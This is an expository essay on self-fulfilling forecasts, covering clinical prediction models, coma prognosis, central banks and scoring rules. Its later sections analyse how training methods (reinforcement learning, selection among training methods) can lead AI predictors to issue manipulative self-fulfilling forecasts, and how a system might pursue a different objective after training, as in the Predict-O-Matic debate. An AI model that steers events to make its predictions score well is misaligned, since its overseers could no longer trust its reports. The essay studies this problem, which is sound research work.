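Suppose the groups are equally large, and that with radiotherapy 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones survive six months. Without radiotherapy, survival in the fast-growing group falls to 20%. These extra deaths widen the gap between the groups, which makes the model look better by raising its AUC from 0.60 to about 0.71.

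The example is hypothetical, but van Amsterdam and colleagues point to a real practice with the same structure, in which doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer partly to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

In this setting, only one type of patient gets a different treatment from before, so any change in the AUC comes from that group. Anyone who knows the earlier policy can therefore work out whether the model helped.

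| What the model forecasts | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises, using the model was | If the AUC falls, using the model was |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome, and doctors treat patients likely to have it | Treat everyone | harmful | beneficial |
| A good outcome, and doctors treat patients likely to have it | Treat no one | beneficial | harmful |
| A bad outcome, and doctors treat patients likely to have it | Treat everyone | beneficial | harmful |
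| A bad outcome, and doctors treat patients likely to have it | Treat no one | harmful | beneficial |

The radiotherapy centre belongs in the first row of the table and the hospital with the preventive drug in the last. The table doesn't depend on how well the model performed on the old data, so passing a validation study doesn't protect patients.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also calculated what would happen under several thousand combinations of assumptions about how common the feature was, how strongly it affected the outcome, how well the treatment worked, and whether it worked better for one group. None of the assumed effects changed the odds of the outcome by more than a factor of 2.5 in either direction. Some harmful models' AUC rose even when the treatment worked about equally well for both groups, sometimes by more than 0.1. So the problem doesn't require unusual treatments, but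 because the calculations used no patient data, they can't show how often it occurs in hospitals.

Checking calibration would have exposed the harm at the radiotherapy centre. The model forecast that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 20% did. The diabetic patients, by contrast, did better than forecast. If nothing else had changed, the direction of the error would be enough to tell a harmful model from a helpful one. In practice, hospitals change other things at the same time, so van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to a random selection of doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients.

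### Earlier treatment and gradual responses

Most hospitals have treated some patients and not others. Suppose experienced surgeons had always given the drug to diabetic patients. The old records would show a 10% infection rate for diabetic patients, the same as for everyone else, and a model fitted to these records would predict 10%. Doctors who trusted that forecast would stop giving diabetic patients the drug, and their infection rate would rise to 30%. To use the forecast safely, doctors would need to know whether it was low because the patients were at low risk or because earlier doctors had given them the drug.

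*2-Step Agent* (2026) gives an example in which a perfectly calibrated forecast leads a doctor to choose too little treatment. A patient's condition contributes 1 point to a health score, and each unit of treatment above a standard dose adds an amount the doctor doesn't know but expects to be about 1. The model forecasts a score of 2. Past patients received one unit above the standard dose on average, so the extra point comes from the treatment. But the doctor believes they received one unit below it, and concludes from the forecast that each added unit lowers the score by 1. The doctor therefore chooses less treatment, and the patient's expected score is a point lower than if the doctor had never seen the forecast. Telling the doctor the true past average prevents the mistake.

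The fixed threshold matters too. Suppose the hospital's doctors respond gradually, so that the share of diabetic patients who get the drug rises evenly from none at a forecast of 10% to all of them at 30%. For a forecast *p* between those values, the infection risk is 0.4 − *p*, so a forecast of 20% is correct. Half the patients get the drug, and 200 in every 1,000 get infections. A forecast of 30% would be badly wrong, but all the patients would get the drug and only 100 in every 1,000 would get infections. A hospital that insisted on a calibrated forecast would therefore accept 100 extra infections per 1,000 patients. Doctors would do better with two forecasts, 30% without the drug and 10% with it.

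### When the outcome hides the error

Most people resuscitated after a cardiac arrest are at first in a coma. Doctors test them for brain damage, and if the prognosis is poor, the doctors and family may decide to withdraw life support. The patient then dies, as forecast, whether or not they would have recovered with continued treatment.

King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, call a forecast that leads to the withdrawal of treatment *transformative* if the patient would have recovered with continued treatment, because the forecast changed the outcome. They call it *operative* if the patient would have had a poor outcome anyway and the forecast changed only how that outcome came about. Nobody can tell afterwards which kind of forecast it was. King and Mertens don't think withdrawing treatment is necessarily a mistake, since everyone involved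 may understand what the decision will do and reasonably want to avoid something worse.

This makes it hard to improve the tests. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) points out that doctors can learn from a good prognosis, because they continue treatment and see whether the patient recovers, but usually can't learn from a poor one. Suppose a test gives 100 patients a poor prognosis, and ten of them would have recovered with treatment. If doctors withdraw treatment from all 100, all of them die, and the test appears to have been right every time.

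The error can also spread to later tests. If researchers try a better test on the same patients and it correctly identifies the ten who could have recovered, the records will show it as wrong ten times. Keeping the new test's results from the treating doctors doesn't prevent this, because those doctors still act on the old test. Mertens and colleagues cite a review in which only nine of 73 studies reported taking even that precaution.

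King and Mertens use the phrase "errors without error signals" for mistaken forecasts that seem accurate because of how people respond to them. In their example, police captains receive daily forecasts of where crime will be high, but a software bug has made the forecasts essentially random. One captain sends extra officers to the forecast areas, where they record more crime, so the forecasts seem accurate. Another keeps her officers away from those areas to reduce their stress, and they record less crime there. Her forecasts fail, which gives her a reason to look for the fault. When a forecast defeats itself in this way, the failure is visible, although whoever investigates may blame the forecaster when the response caused it.

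The same difficulty affects decisions about who gets scarce equipment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies patients a machine that does the work of the lungs if their forecast chance of survival is below 10%. People who have had stem-cell transplants might fall below that threshold. Improvements in the technology might later allow it to help some of them, but the hospital would never find out, because none of them would get the machine.

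### How large the effect is in coma care

Treatment is withdrawn often enough that the effect could be large. *Clinical outcomes and end-of-life treatment in 596 patients* reports that 71% of hospital deaths among patients with isolated brain injuries in two Dutch trauma centres followed the withdrawal of life support. That figure doesn't show how many of those patients could have recovered.

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, reviewed 1,431 patients from one American centre who had died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest when doctors might have limited treatment. Three or four specialists from a panel of 38 studied each case, and each estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if full treatment had continued.

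In 64% of cases, at least one specialist put the chance at 1% or more, and in 16% they all did. In 14% of cases, at least one specialist put it at 10% or more, but they all did for only 18 patients, about 1% of the total. The median estimate was below 1%.

These figures suggest that a few of the patients could have recovered, but not most of them. The figures are judgements, not outcomes. Knowing that the patients had died may have made the specialists more pessimistic, and they had learned from records in which a poor prognosis nearly always came true.

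Patients whose treatment continued despite a poor prognosis provide more direct evidence. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* reports no unexpected late recoveries among such patients. The hospital combined several kinds of test and usually waited at least seven days before deciding, so the result may not apply to quicker decisions. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* reports that doctors at another hospital limited treatment early for about a third of the patients whose prognosis was still indeterminate. Self-fulfilling forecasts are probably rare after careful testing and a long wait, and more common when doctors decide early.

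*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that AI systems could give less weight to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced. This alone can't remove the problem, because doctors choose whom to stop treating based on the patients' condition. The patients they keep treating are therefore unusual, as Elmer and colleagues note, and a system that learned mainly from them might be too optimistic about everyone else.

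### Central banks and regulators

In *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (1997), the economists Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford examined the idea that a central bank should adjust its policy to keep private forecasts of inflation at its target. Private forecasters may know things about the economy that the bank doesn't. But if the policy worked perfectly, the forecast would always equal the target, and the bank could learn nothing from it.

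Suppose the inflation target is 2%. If the bank didn't raise interest rates, inflation would be 2% plus a shock that only the forecasters can see. For every point by which the forecast exceeds 2%, the bank raises rates enough to lower inflation by *k* points. If the shock is one point, the correct forecast is 1/(1 + *k*) points above the target. It is 2.5% when *k* is 1, 2.1% when *k* is 9, and 2.01% when *k* is 99.

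All these forecasts are correct, and the more strongly the bank reacts, the closer inflation comes to the target. But the bank then has to work out the size of the shock from a smaller gap between the forecast and the target. When *k* is 9, the bank should respond to a forecast of 2.1% by lowering inflation by 0.9 points. If it misreads the forecast as 2.2%, it lowers inflation by 1.8 points, to 1.2%. Forecasters also have less reason to study the economy if they know that "about 2%" will always be right.

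In a much fuller model, Bernanke and Woodford show that if the bank insists on keeping the forecast exactly at the target, usually no forecast remains correct given the policy it leads to. Other rules based on forecasts can have the opposite problem of allowing many correct forecasts. Bernanke and Woodford conclude that private forecasts may be useful to a central bank, but that the bank still needs its own model of the economy.

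Market prices are forecasts of a kind, and regulators who act on them can have the same problem. Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Prescott analysed this in *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (2010). Suppose a weak bank's shares are worth $40 if the regulator leaves it alone and $60 if the regulator steps in. A sounder bank's shares are worth $60 without help. If traders expect the regulator to rescue only weak banks, both banks' shares trade at $60, so the regulator can't tell from the price which one to rescue. If the regulator leaves both alone, the weak bank's shares fall to $40. The lower price shows which bank is weak, but if the regulator then starts rescuing banks whose shares trade at $40, the price will rise back to $60.

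So the price is most informative when the regulator ignores it. Bond and colleagues find that regulators can learn more from prices if they have good information of their own, because they can then rule out some explanations for a given price. They also discuss a security that pays out only if the regulator intervenes. Its price would be high for the weak bank and low for the sound one, even when their shares cost the same.

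### Judging a warning that worked

Although the forecast that 30% of diabetic patients would get infections was wrong about what happened, it was right about what would have happened without the drug. A warning is usually a forecast of what will happen if nobody acts, so it seems unfair to count it as a failure because people listened to it. In the Bible, Jonah tells the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in forty days, and God spares the city because they repent.

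But a prophet who invented the danger could have the same record. If a precaution always works, the absence of a disaster after people take it is no evidence of whether the warning was justified.

When a precaution only partly works, and other research has measured its effect, outcomes can still show whether the forecast was accurate. Suppose a hospital forecasts a 30% risk of infection for a group of patients and gives them a drug that trials have found cuts the risk by two-thirds. An infection rate of 10% among them implies a rate of 30% without treatment, so the forecast was accurate. A rate of 5% implies an untreated rate of only 15%, so the forecast was too high. This method needs many similar cases, so hospitals can use it, but it can't be used to check a single forecast of a war or a pandemic.

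Another approach is to look at places where nobody acted on the warning. If one city hires more police after a forecast of rising crime and its neighbour doesn't, the neighbour's crime rate gives some idea of what would have happened without the extra police. But some criminals may have moved to the neighbour because of the extra police, which would make the forecast look more accurate than it was.

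The forecaster can also make the warning conditional by saying that 30% of patients will get infections *unless* they take the drug. A lower infection rate among treated patients then doesn't count against the forecast. But if every patient takes the drug, nobody observes the infection rate without it, so a careless forecaster can make the same claim with little risk of being proved wrong.

These difficulties affect what leaders choose to do. The economist Alex Tabarrok calls the political version the prophet's paradox. A leader who spends money to prevent a disaster may get no credit, because voters see the cost and not the disaster. This suggests that leaders will take too few precautions. But a leader can also spend money on an imaginary danger and then claim to have prevented it, and voters may be happy to pay for precautions that have other benefits, such as a new park that also absorbs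 floodwater. So it is hard to say in general whether leaders will do too little or too much.

Whether a forecast can be checked after people act on it depends partly on what evidence the averted disaster leaves behind. If a city builds a flood wall and the river rises, a gauge on the wall shows how deep the water would have been in the streets. But if a country enlarges its army after a warning of invasion and no invasion comes, there is no similar way to measure what the army prevented.

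## Rewarding accuracy when forecasts have effects

Proper scoring rules such as the Brier score make honesty pay as long as the report doesn't affect the event. When it does, the expected Brier score becomes

(*p* − *f*(*p*))² + *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)).

A forecaster who wants a low score can now get one in two ways. Making the report more accurate reduces the first term, and making the event more predictable reduces the second. These aims usually conflict, and when they do, the report with the best expected score is inaccurate.

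### Why exaggeration pays

Suppose that when an analyst publishes a forecast of *p*, the chance of a run on a bank becomes 0.56 + 0.2*p*. The only accurate forecast is 0.70, which has an expected Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. If the analyst publishes 0.71 instead, the chance of a run rises to 0.702. The forecast is now 0.008 too high, which adds only 0.000064 to the expected score because the error is squared. But the outcome is also slightly more predictable, which lowers the expected score by about 0.0008, more than ten times as much.

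Larger exaggerations eventually cost more than they gain. The best report is about 0.767.

| Report | True chance of a run | Squared error | Unpredictability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.2100 |
| 0.767 | 0.713 | 0.0028 | 0.2045 | 0.2073 |
| 0.850 | 0.730 | 0.0144 | 0.1971 | 0.2115 |

The incentive arises because the Brier score gives the analyst a stake in the outcome. If she has reported 0.70, she scores 0.09 if there is a run and 0.49 if there isn't, so she has a reason to hope for a run. If she reports *p*, her stake in a run is *p*² − (1 − *p*)², or 2*p* − 1. The stake is negative when *p* is below one half, which gives her a reason to hope the bank survives. It is zero when *p* is exactly one half, because she then scores 0.25 either way.

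Write *f*′(*p*) for the slope of the response function, meaning how fast the event's probability rises as the report rises. Raising the report changes the expected score at the rate

2(*p* − *f*(*p*)) − *f*′(*p*)(2*p* − 1).

The first part is the cost of being further from the truth. The second is the forecaster's stake multiplied by the report's effect on the event. If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, the two parts must balance there, so

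*p* − *f*(*p*) = *f*′(*p*)(*p* − ½).

The left side is the report's error. It is zero only if *f*′(*p*) = 0 or *p* = ½, so a correct report between 0 and 1 can get the best score only in those two cases.

This is another version of the claim that a calibrated forecaster has no influence, and it applies to forecasters who choose whichever report scores best. It rules out less than the original claim. *f*′(*p*) = 0 means only that slightly different reports would have had almost the same effect. A bulletin that frightens depositors equally whatever number it contains gives the forecaster no reason to misreport. The condition also doesn't cover correct reports of 0 or 1. These have a perfect expected score of 0, so a forecaster who can make an event certain by announcing it has no reason to lie.

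A correct report of 0.5 does not always score well either. When the chance of a run at this bank is 0.2 + 0.6*p*, the only correct report is 0.5, and its expected score of 0.25 is the worst any report can get. Reports of 0 and 1 both have an expected score of 0.20, the best available. Reporting 0 leaves a 20% chance of a run and reporting 1 leaves an 80% chance, but an analyst who cares only about her score has no reason to prefer one to the other.

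Forecasters sometimes gain by understating a chance rather than exaggerating it. In the earlier election, where a confident forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home, the correct report is about 0.78, but the best-scoring report is about 0.70, which brings out enough supporters to give the favourite an 83% chance. The response slopes down here, so understating the favourite's chance makes the result more predictable.

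### Other ways of paying forecasters

Switching to a different proper scoring rule changes the size of the error but doesn't remove the incentive to report inaccurately. To get people to report higher probabilities for events they think are more likely, a rule must make higher reports score relatively better when the event happens. The forecaster's stake in the event, which is the score if it happens minus the score if it doesn't, therefore rises with the report and can be zero for at most one report. For smooth rules, the error of the best report *p* is *f*′(*p*) multiplied by the stake and divided by the rate at which the stake rises, where *f*(*p*) is the event's probability given that report.

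The *logarithmic score* rewards a forecaster with the logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. At the bank with the response 0.56 + 0.2*p*, an analyst paid this way would do best to report about 0.752. The true chance would then be about 0.710, so the error would be about four percentage points instead of five.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if someone picks a response function at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability 1 no correct report strictly between 0 and 1 has the best expected score. For such a report to be best, the response function would have to be level where it meets the diagonal, or meet the diagonal where the forecaster has no stake in the outcome. The theorem doesn't address the size of the error in the best-scoring report, which may be tiny.

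Under the Brier score, the error of the best report is also limited. If *L* is the steepest slope of the response in either direction, the error is at most *L* times the report's distance from one half, and so never more than *L*/2. In the bank example, *L* is 0.2 and the best report is 0.267 above one half, so the limit is 0.053, which equals the actual error. If *L* is below 1, the best report also differs from the correct one by at most *L*/(1 − *L*) times its distance from one half. In the example, this limit is 0.067, which equals the gap between the best report, 0.767, and the correct one, 0.70.

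For events that either happen or don't, a scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes if the stake rises so steeply that a small misreport loses the forecaster more than they can gain by influencing the event. Oesterheld and colleagues use a stake that grows exponentially, in proportion to *e*^(*Kp*), which limits the error to *L*/*K*. To keep the error within one percentage point when *L* is 0.2, *K* must be 20. But the penalties then vary enormously. If misreporting by one point costs the forecaster a cent on average when the true chance is 25%, the same mistake costs about $220 when it is 75%. The researchers prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has the same drawback, and warn that an AI system trained with one might learn to predict well only where the stakes are high.

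Even this rule doesn't make the forecaster indifferent between correct reports. At the newspaper's bank, where 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all correct, the forecaster scores best with a report near 0.9, because the reward for a correct report rises with the probability reported. If the designer instead asks for the probability that the bank *survives*, the forecaster scores best with a report that leaves the chance of a run near 0.1. The ordinary Brier score does worse than either version of the rule, because the forecaster scores best by reporting that a run is certain, which raises the chance of one to about 95%.

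With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error if the designer knows only *L* about the response. When *L* is small, the smallest error a rule can guarantee shrinks no faster than in proportion to *L*. To guarantee a smaller error, designers would need to know more about how people respond, or use something other than a proper scoring rule.

Audits can also reduce exaggeration. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* adds an expected penalty that grows with the square of the gap between the report and the event's original probability. If the bank's baseline is 0.70 and the penalty is 0.6 times the squared gap, the analyst's best report falls from 0.767 to 0.733, which halves the exaggeration. No finite penalty of this kind eliminates exaggeration while the forecaster is also paid by score, because the penalty for a tiny exaggeration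 is smaller than the gain in score. The penalty eliminates it only if the forecaster gets a fixed salary instead, so that avoiding the penalty is the only incentive left. The auditor also needs a way to learn the original probability, and someone who already knew it might not need the forecaster.

### How large the errors could be

Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasters who know exactly how people will respond and choose the report with the best expected score. For yes-or-no events, they used straight-line responses with slopes from 0 to 1. Under the Brier score, the largest error matched the theoretical limit for slopes up to 0.5, reaching 25 percentage points at 0.5. It shrank for steeper slopes because the event's probability then moves closer to whatever the forecaster reports, as happened with the shopkeeper Emil's notices.

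They also generated 1,000 random linear responses to forecasts over five outcomes, and their program found the best report within two minutes for 948 of them. The error, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported and true probabilities, averaged 0.100, with a median of about 0.076. A forecast that is seven percentage points too high for one outcome and seven too low for another has an error of about 0.1. Errors tended to be larger when forecasts had more effect, but the correlation was only 0.31, and the location of the correct forecast mattered more.

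These errors are large enough to matter to someone deciding whether to move their savings. But the responses were generated at random, not taken from data about real audiences, and few real forecasters know how people would respond to every number they might publish. Without knowing how the response changes with the forecast, a forecaster can't work out which exaggeration would earn a higher reward.

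A reader who knew how depositors respond to the forecast could correct for the exaggeration. If the analyst reports 0.767, the reader could calculate that the true chance is 0.713. But if many depositors start doing this, they will respond to 0.767 as they used to respond to a lower number. This changes the response function, which in turn changes the report that scores best.

### Optimal reports and stable reports

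Machine learning researchers would call the report of 0.767 *performatively optimal*, because it has the best expected score once its own effects are included. The report of 0.70 is only *performatively stable*, which means that no other report would have scored better on the outcomes it produced. For probability forecasts scored by a strictly proper rule, a report is stable exactly when it is correct. Kehrenberg and colleagues trace the field to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues, which applied optimality and stability to predictive models in general.

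The optimal report, 0.767, looks like a mistake to anyone who assumes that forecasts don't affect outcomes. After the analyst has reported it many times, runs have occurred in 71.3% of cases, so it seems she could improve her score from 0.2073 to 0.2045 by reporting 0.713. But if she does, the chance of a run falls to 0.703 and her expected score gets worse, rising to 0.2090. If she kept adjusting her report to match the observed frequency, she would end up at 0.70, with a score of 0.2100.

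Kehrenberg and colleagues note that neither stability nor optimality implies the other. At the bank where 0.5 was the only correct report, that report is stable but has the worst possible score. They also note that stability is easier to check. An analyst can test it using only the outcomes that followed the report, but to show that the report is optimal, she would have to know what would have followed every other report.

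Treutlein and Hudson, two of Oesterheld's co-authors, explain the difference with a game. One player chooses the report *p* and wants it to match the probability *q*. The other chooses *q* and wants it to equal *f*(*p*). If each takes the other's choice as given, then in equilibrium *p* = *q* = *f*(*p*), so the report is correct. If the first player instead moves first, knowing that the second will respond with *f*(*p*), she picks the *p* that leads to the best score, which is the optimal report. The two versions have the same scoring rule and response function, and differ only in whether the forecaster takes the effect of her own report into account.

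### Training that ignores the report's effect

The simplest way to ignore the effect is to keep retraining the forecaster on the latest outcomes. This amounts to repeated re-forecasting, so it can overshoot when the outcome falls steeply as the forecast rises. That happened in the wheat market where the price was 20 − 1.5*P*.

Most machine learning systems learn in smaller steps, by *gradient descent*. The program calculates how slight changes to the system's internal numbers would affect the score, then adjusts them a little in the direction that improves the score. A *stop-gradient* is an instruction to treat a quantity as constant during this calculation, even if it depends on the numbers being adjusted. With a stop-gradient on *f*(*p*), the rate of change of the expected Brier score is 2(*p* − *f*(*p*)), which no longer includes the term containing the forecaster's stake, so the adjustments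 stop only when the report is correct.

Small steps can also prevent overshooting. If the wheat forecaster starts at $7 and moves only a fifth of the way towards each observed price, the next forecasts are $7.50, $7.75 and about $7.88, approaching the correct $8. Treutlein and Hudson show that, with a suitable scoring rule and small enough steps, gradient training approaches a nearby correct report whenever the response rises less steeply than the diagonal at that report, even if the response falls steeply. Training still moves away from correct reports where the response rises faster than the diagonal, such as 0.6 at the newspaper's bank. If the response jumps across the diagonal, as in the Covid example, the forecasts hover around the threshold and are always badly wrong.

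Ordinary training on observed outcomes has a built-in stop-gradient. Suppose a system reports 0.767 and a run follows. The program records the outcome as 1 and calculates how a slightly different report would have scored on that outcome, without accounting for whether that report would have changed it. If there is no run, the program records a 0 and does the same calculation. On average, these adjustments lower the report towards 0.713. The lower report reduces the chance of a run, so further adjustments move the report towards 0.70.

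Treutlein and Hudson prove a similar result about *regret*, which is how much better a forecaster could have done. They compare the forecaster with a rival who knows the event's probability after each published report, but not how the event will turn out. The rival's own reports have no effect. An analyst who always reports 0.767 has an average regret of about 0.0028, because the rival reports 0.713. One who always reports 0.70 has no regret, although her score is worse than the first analyst's. If *f* is continuous over the range of reports and a few technical conditions hold, average regret shrinks to zero exactly when the average error does. The reports needn't settle on a single value, since a forecaster could keep switching between several correct ones.

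If researchers instead define regret by comparing the forecaster's score with the score each alternative report would have earned after changing the event, low regret requires an optimal report, so the incentive to exaggerate returns.

Dividing influence among many people can also weaken the incentive to misreport. In Treutlein and Hudson's simplified prediction market, each trader submits a probability, and the market publishes a weighted average and pays each trader by a proper scoring rule. A trader with a small weight has almost as large a stake in the event as a lone forecaster, but very little influence over it. Suppose the chance of the run is 0.56 + 0.2*p* when the published forecast is *p*. If ten traders have equal weight, each does best to report about 0.705, when the true chance is 0.701. With a hundred traders, the error is about 0.0004. One trader with a very large weight can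 still distort the published average, even if all the small traders are accurate.

Gradient training that ignores a report's effect can still lead the newspaper's system to its correct but ruinous forecast of 0.9. Treutlein and Hudson think the safest systems would predict only things they can't influence. They prefer stop-gradients to direct optimization because stop-gradients give people accurate reports, and because the system doesn't choose among correct reports to suit a goal of its own. Which correct report it gives depends on where training started and how the method works.

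### How the incentive can return

Some methods train a system on the scores that its different reports actually get. The system might try reports at random, record the average score for each, and favour the best. This approach is common in *reinforcement learning*, which trains systems by rewarding successful actions. The system will eventually find the optimal report even if nobody has told it that its reports affect anything.

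Detecting small effects this way would take many forecasts. Reports of 0.70 and 0.767 have expected scores only 0.0027 apart, while individual scores vary far more. A system would need about 50,000 forecasts of each kind before the difference was likely to be statistically significant at the 5% level. At the bank with the response 0.2 + 0.6*p*, where the correct report scores 0.25 and a report of 0 scores 0.20, about 250 of each would be enough.

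The incentive can also enter through the choice of training method. Treutlein and Hudson, citing 2020 work by Krueger and colleagues, note that a stop-gradient can fail if engineers search automatically over learning methods and keep those with the best total score. Suppose they train many versions of the bank forecaster, all with stop-gradients, and a quirk makes one settle at 0.767 instead of 0.70. That version has the best average score, so with enough data the search will select it. The stop-gradients kept the forecast's influence out of each version's training, but the scores used to compare versions still included its effects. Engineers could select for influence while believing they were selecting only for accuracy.

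A good training method doesn't guarantee that a system will behave as intended after training. Treutlein and Hudson caution that a system might follow the right incentives on its training examples and still pursue a different objective when it makes new predictions.

### The Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* raises these problems through a story about a machine that answers questions about the future. People have argued from it that a system built only to predict accurately may still come to steer events. If some of its answers are self-fulfilling, a process that favours accurate answers may favour those, even if nobody designed the machine to manipulate people.

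In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John Maxwell (2019) replied that a predictor wouldn't do this by default. A machine learning system trained on facts about itself treats them like any other facts. Its model of the world might include a box that makes predictions, but it wouldn't identify that box as itself without some special mechanism. To predict the box's next output, it might try to simulate the box, which would then have to simulate itself, and so on endlessly. More likely, it would use a rough description of the box. Maxwell offered a prize for a clear account of how such a system could still go wrong.

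Some commenters doubted that a capable system would remain ignorant of itself. One argued that a self-ignorant system would have to store its method of prediction twice, once to make predictions and once to describe the box. Training tends to favour simpler systems, so it would favour one that used the same machinery for both. Maxwell answered that a system could do this without knowing that it was the box.

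The discussion produced a more useful distinction, between training only on old records and training on what happens after people hear the system's answers. In the first case, the answers can't have affected the records, so nothing in training favours answers that make themselves true. In the second case, training can favour them. Maxwell's defence fits the first case much better than the second. Treutlein and Hudson's results show that the second case also has to be divided, because gradient training with fixed outcomes leads towards correct reports, while trial and error leads towards whichever reports score best.

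Another commenter showed that a system can drift towards self-fulfilling answers even if it assumes that its predictions have no effect. Suppose a machine predicts either A or B each day. When it predicts A, A happens 99% of the time, and when it predicts B, B always happens. The machine estimates how often A happens from the record and predicts A at random with that probability. Predicting A occasionally produces a B, but predicting B never produces an A, so A's share of the record gradually shrinks towards zero and the machine ends up predicting B almost every time.

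This drift could be far too slow to matter. If the machine gives every past day equal weight, halving the average share of A takes about 10³⁰ times as many days as it has already run. The drift is much faster when one prophecy is clearly less reliable than the other. If predictions of A came true only half the time, halving its average share would take four times as many days as the machine has already run.

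Maxwell came to accept that a system could reach self-fulfilling answers without self-awareness. His follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, describes a machine that forecasts by writing a story about the future and revising it until it seems plausible. Suppose the machine has information that a second predictor is nearly always right and that an important official will probably consult it. A story in which the second predictor is wrong seems implausible, so the machine changes that predictor's forecast to match what happens next. But the official would act differently on the new forecast, so the machine must change the events too. The revisions may end only when the forecast and the events agree, leaving a forecast that comes true once the official hears it.

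Maxwell later conceded that this wouldn't always happen, since a revision that makes one part of the story more plausible can make another part less so. But he thought a thorough search would still tend to find a self-fulfilling forecast, because stories with one are among the most plausible. A program that wrote a million versions and discarded the unlikely ones would get the same result without revising any of them, because it would discard the versions in which a trusted forecast fails.

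He also describes a simpler route, through the people who use the machine. They ask a question, act on the answer, and ask again. Each new answer reflects how people are responding to the last one, so the answers can converge as the newspaper's repeated forecasts did. The predictions of two machines could also converge if each machine receives the other's. Neither case requires a machine to represent itself as one of the causes of what it predicts.

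## Reasoners that assign probabilities to their own probabilities

A forecast of a bank run can cause one only if depositors hear it. But the truth of some statements depends directly on a person's probabilities. For example, whether "Ida thinks rain is likely" is true depends on the probability she gives to rain, even if she never tells anyone.

Beliefs are *reflectively consistent* if they remain right when the reasoner takes into account that it holds them. Decision theorists also use the term in a different sense, for an agent that would not choose to alter its own decision procedure. A gambler may correctly predict that he will bet this week's wages and also wish for a pill that would stop him. He has no reason to revise his prediction, so his beliefs are reflectively consistent, but he would change how he makes decisions if he could.

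### Trusting one's own probabilities

For beliefs about an event *A*, reflective consistency requires *self-trust*:

P(*A* | my probability of *A* is *p*) = *p*.

This applies to private opinions the earlier condition that an analyst's opinion shouldn't change when she learns her own report. The condition is easy to meet for rain, because you learn nothing new about the weather by noticing that you give rain a 70% chance.

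In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a similar rule for future beliefs, the principle of *Reflection*. As *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) states it, if there is some chance that your new probability for a hypothesis *H* will be *r*, then

P(*H* | my new probability of *H* is *r*) = *r*.

Your probability today should equal the average of the probabilities you might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely you are to have each. Briggs states roughly this principle in *Distorted Reflection*. If you think that tomorrow you are equally likely to give rain a 60% or a 90% chance, you should give it a 75% chance today.

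Van Fraassen defended Reflection with a *diachronic Dutch book*, a set of bets made at different times that together guarantee a loss. Suppose Ida gives *H* a 60% chance today, conditional on her giving it 40% tomorrow. A bookmaker sells her a ticket for 60 cents that pays a dollar if *H* is true, and agrees to cancel the sale if her probability tomorrow is not 40%. If it is 40%, he buys the ticket back for 40 cents, which she then considers fair, and she has lost 20 cents. By adding a small side bet on whether her probability will be 40%, he can guarantee that she loses money either way.

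Most philosophers nevertheless find Reflection implausible, because people can foresee that they will form beliefs badly. A man who expects that at midnight he will be drunk and 95% sure he can drive home safely shouldn't be 95% sure of it now. Someone who knows that tomorrow's evidence will be misleading shouldn't now adopt the belief it will produce. Forgetting raises the same problem. You may be certain that you had soup for lunch today and expect to give it only a 5% chance a year from now, but that is no reason to doubt it now. Van Fraassen (1995) replied that most of the critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would disturb his judgement. He also offered a new argument for Reflection that didn't rely on Dutch books.

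The Dutch book shows that the drinker will lose money if he bets both before and after drinking, but he loses it because he gets drunk. Adopting his midnight confidence in advance wouldn't make him any more reasonable. This worries even philosophers who have no interest in Reflection because, as Briggs explains, an argument of the same kind supports conditionalization, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. If the argument fails for Reflection, it may fail for conditionalization too.

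*Reflections on reflection* examines another defence of Reflection. Van Fraassen holds that someone who says "rain seems 70% likely to me" is making a commitment rather than describing herself. Someone who makes a promise can't sensibly add that she will probably break it, and disowning one's future opinions may be odd in a similar way. The paper argues that Reflection, properly interpreted, is less counterintuitive than it appears. Even so, the drinker should leave his car keys with a friend rather than trust his later opinion that he can drive.

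It seems best to limit the reflection principle to changes for the better. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, takes van Fraassen's original principle to concern learning and other favourable changes, not drinking or forgetting. Spohn also mentions a version without numbers that Binkley proposed in 1968: if you believe now that you will believe something tomorrow, you should believe it now. Binkley used it to analyse the surprise examination paradox. A teacher announces a test next week that the pupils won't expect the evening before. The pupils reason that it can't be on Friday, since they would expect it by Thursday evening. With Friday excluded, they rule out Thursday in the same way, then every other day. The teacher gives the test on Tuesday, and it surprises them all.

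### A sentence about its own probability

The teacher's announcement is troublesome because its truth depends partly on how likely the pupils think it is. The same difficulty arises with the sentence *L*, which says "My probability for *L* is below 0.5", where "my" refers to a particular reasoner. Logicians have a standard way to construct such sentences in any language that can describe the reasoner's probabilities.

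The response function of *L* is *f*(*p*) = 1 if *p* is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Frieda used the same rule to decide whether to open her shop, but she had to read the newspaper first and could have changed her habits, whereas *L* depends on *p* by definition.

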